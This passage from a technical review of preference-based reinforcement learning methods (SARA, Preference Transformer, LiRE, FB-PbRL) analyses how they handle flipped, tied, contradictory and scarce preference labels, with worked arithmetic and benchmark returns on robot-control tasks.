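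Li, Kethireddy and Das also used vision-language models as labellers. Qwen 2.5 VL with 7 billion parameters mislabelled 45.8% of pairs on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and most of its errors were on similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with uniform flips at the same error rate. The pattern was less clear on a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. The 32-billion-parameter model mislabelled 35.6% of pairs on this task, and its labels gave a return of 301, compared with 362 with uniform flips. Agents failed to solve the task with either kind of label. The larger models had only one run each. Still, the CartPole result shows that the effect of label errors depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many.

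### Ties

Rajaram and colleagues did not change neutral labels when they injected flips. The first version of their paper lists 38% of the 500 pairs for hopper medium-replay as neutral, which leaves 310 pairs with a preference. A flip rate of 20% therefore reverses 62 labels, or 12.4% of all 500, and a flip rate of 40% reverses 24.8%.

Because both clips of a neutral pair go into both of SARA's sets, the preferred set has 690 entries (310 winners and 380 clips from the 190 neutral pairs), and the non-preferred set is the same size. At a flip rate of 20%, the preferred set contains:

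| Source of the clip | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True winners | 248 | 36% |
| True losers, moved in by a flip | 62 | 9% |
| Tied pairs, also in the non-preferred set | 380 | 55% |

More than half of the clips in the set that defines SARA's target are tied clips, which nobody preferred to anything. In a plain average, their contributions cancel in the difference between the preferred and non-preferred means. The difference shrinks to 45% of its size, and flipped labels shrink it further to 27%, but its direction stays the same. The preferred mean on its own moves towards the average tied clip. If labellers mostly called pairs equal because both hoppers fell over, the target would move towards falling over. The version of the reward that also subtracts similarity to the non-preferred set should be safer here. The t-SNE plot of SARA's embeddings doesn't show how the encoder treats tied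 clips, because Rajaram and colleagues left them out.

A tie trains a Bradley-Terry model to shrink the gap between the two summed rewards. When the gap is 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.38. Li, Kethireddy and Das discard ties, while Yang and colleagues enter each tied pair twice, once in each order, which gives exactly twice the usual loss for a tie.

Rajaram and colleagues compared training with and without tied pairs, using the original labels. On hopper medium-replay, removing the ties raised PT's return from 74.5 to 86.7, while SARA's barely changed, from 84.7 to 84.4. PT therefore went from ten points behind SARA to two points ahead. On hopper medium-expert, however, removing the ties lowered PT's return from 89.6 to 59.9. That dataset has only 100 pairs, so the ties may have kept PT from overfitting.

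PT's runs vary a lot on both datasets. If the runs without ties vary as much as those with them, the 12-point gain is about as large as the upper bound on its standard error, and the 30-point loss is about twice that bound. These results show that SARA is insensitive to ties on hopper medium-replay, and that a routine choice about the data can change PT's score by more than SARA's lead with clean labels. They don't show that ties harm Bradley-Terry models in general.

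Random flips also leave out mistakes about ties. A labeller who can't tell two clips apart may pick one anyway, and a tired one may press "equal" when one clip is clearly better. Both mistakes are milder than a flip, because a guess between equal clips favours neither on average, and an unnecessary tie removes the pair's contribution to the difference in means without reversing it.

### Contradictions and conflicting goals

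When a person prefers A to B one day and B to A the next, SARA puts both clips in both sets, as it does for a tie. The two Bradley-Terry losses likewise add up to twice the loss for a tie. If the labels form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each clip enters each of SARA's sets once, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. In both cases, neither method ranks one clip above another, which is reasonable when the labels give no overall order.

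SARA's reward gives every trajectory a number, so its rankings are always transitive. It is therefore hard to see why Rajaram and colleagues list as a limitation that SARA "does not guarantee transitive preference orderings". They suggest that this matters little because human preferences aren't transitive either. SARA does lack any guarantee that its ranking will match a consistent set of labels, but that is a different problem, and human inconsistency doesn't excuse it. Neither SARA nor a Bradley-Terry reward can represent cyclic preferences, so these give no reason to choose SARA.

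Pooling can reward the wrong behaviour when labellers want different things. Suppose half of them want a fast walk and half a slow one, everyone dislikes falls, and the encoder places fast and slow walks at right angles. The average of the preferred clips then points halfway between the two walks. Each walk has a cosine of 0.71 with that average, while a gait whose embedding lies exactly between them has a cosine of 1, so SARA would give the highest reward to a compromise that no labeller wanted. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels would score both walks above a fall and about equal to each other. Its score for the compromise would depend on how the network generalises, but the formula itself does not favour intermediate gaits.

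Rajaram and colleagues propose splitting the preferred set into categories such as "preferred-fast" and "preferred-slow", each with its own vector, and training them against each other and against the non-preferred set. They haven't tested this, because it needs datasets that record each labeller's criterion. Someone would also have to choose which vector the agent should follow. With two subsets per category, the loss would pull each subset's vector towards one other vector and push it away from four, two of which belong to the other preferred category. It would push fast walks away from slow walks as hard as from falls, and the vectors might no longer capture what good walks have in common.

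The labellers in the robot experiments received one set of criteria per task, so conflicting goals should be rare. Conflicting goals would matter more with untrained labellers, for whom Rajaram and colleagues recommend SARA.

### How many labels are enough

SARA's experiments use either 100 or 500 labelled pairs, but Rajaram and colleagues don't vary the number within a dataset, so comparing datasets gives only a rough idea of its effect. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, SARA lost an average of 14.4 points on the two datasets with 500 pairs and 3.6 on the four with 100. PT lost 14.3 and 16.2 respectively. SARA's smaller loss with 100 pairs may reflect the tasks rather than the number of labels. The datasets with 500 pairs are the medium-replay ones, on which the reward matters most, and two of the four with 100 contain so many expert runs that a poor reward may do little harm. Training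 SARA on random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 of the hopper medium-replay pairs would show the effect of the number of labels on a single task.

Among pairwise methods, extra labels did not help PT on Meta-World but helped RIME a lot at a high error rate. LiRE, from Choi and colleagues, gets more information from each judgement by building ranked lists. Sorting 100 clips by binary search takes at most 573 judgements and gives an order for all 4,950 pairs. This requires control over which clips the labeller compares next, so LiRE can't build its lists from an existing set of unrelated pairs. Yang and colleagues blame LiRE's dependence on repeated clips for its low scores on the two pen datasets (4.5 and 14.4, against 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO).

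Ranked lists could also help SARA, although nobody has reported trying them. SARA doesn't need pairs, so it could take the top half of a list as its preferred set. If the judgements are correct, that set would contain no clips from the bottom half, whereas a set of winners from random pairs can include some.

The best evidence about scarce labels comes from learning a representation before using any labels. Yang and colleagues' FB-PbRL first trains two networks, $F$ and $B$, on unlabelled recordings. The inner product of their outputs, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$, estimates how often an agent that starts with action $a$ in state $s$, and then follows the behaviour specified by the vector $z$, will reach state $s'$ and take action $a'$, with later visits counting for less. For a given reward $r$, the right $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the data, and the best action is the one with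 the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. After this training, the labels are needed only to choose $z$, typically a few hundred numbers, rather than to train a network from scratch to represent movement.

To find that vector, FB-PbRL averages $B$ over each clip, giving $z^+$ for the preferred clip of a pair and $z^-$ for the other, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)}+e^{\cos(z,\,z^-)}}$$

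Yang and colleagues compare this loss to the contrastive loss of SimCLR, but it is also a Bradley-Terry loss in which a clip's score is its cosine similarity to $z$, so similarity scores and pairwise comparisons are compatible. The bounded cosine also limits the effect of wrong labels. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the loss gradient with respect to that difference is at most 7.4 times as large for a flipped label as for a correct one. A second stage adjusts the networks and $z$ together.

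Yang and colleagues varied the number of program-generated labels on four quadruped tasks. Cutting the number from 2,000 pairs to 200 lowered the return by only about 10%, and the method outperformed OPRL, a Bradley-Terry method that chooses its own comparisons, at every label count. The cut may be less severe than it sounds, because the 2,000 pairs reuse 400 short clips about ten times each, so 200 pairs could still cover every clip once. Labels were scarcer in this respect for SARA and PT, which used 100 pairs of much longer clips on most tasks.

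Yang and colleagues also trained a version that combines the pre-trained networks with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. The table compares its average returns with those of the full method and of LiRE, which does not use this pre-training.

| Robot | LiRE | Pre-trained networks, Bradley-Terry reward | Full FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 233 | 601 | 795 |
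| Quadruped | 379 | 714 | 847 |

The pre-trained version with a Bradley-Terry reward achieves roughly two thirds to three quarters of the full method's gain over LiRE. LiRE also trains its policy differently, so pre-training may not account for all of this gain, but a Bradley-Terry reward looks much stronger when it doesn't have to learn its features from the labels. The recordings came from agents exploring without a task and covered some places poorly. On a navigation task with a target in a rarely visited corner, the full method scored only 6 with 2,000 pairs, so unlabelled data can't replace labels for behaviour it doesn't contain.

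SARA trains both of its encoders only on the labelled clips and uses the thousands of unlabelled recordings in the dataset only to compute rewards. Pre-training its trajectory encoder on those recordings would leave it less to learn from the labels and might make wrong labels harder to memorise. PT could use the same encoder, so a fair comparison under scarce labels would give both methods the pre-trained encoder.
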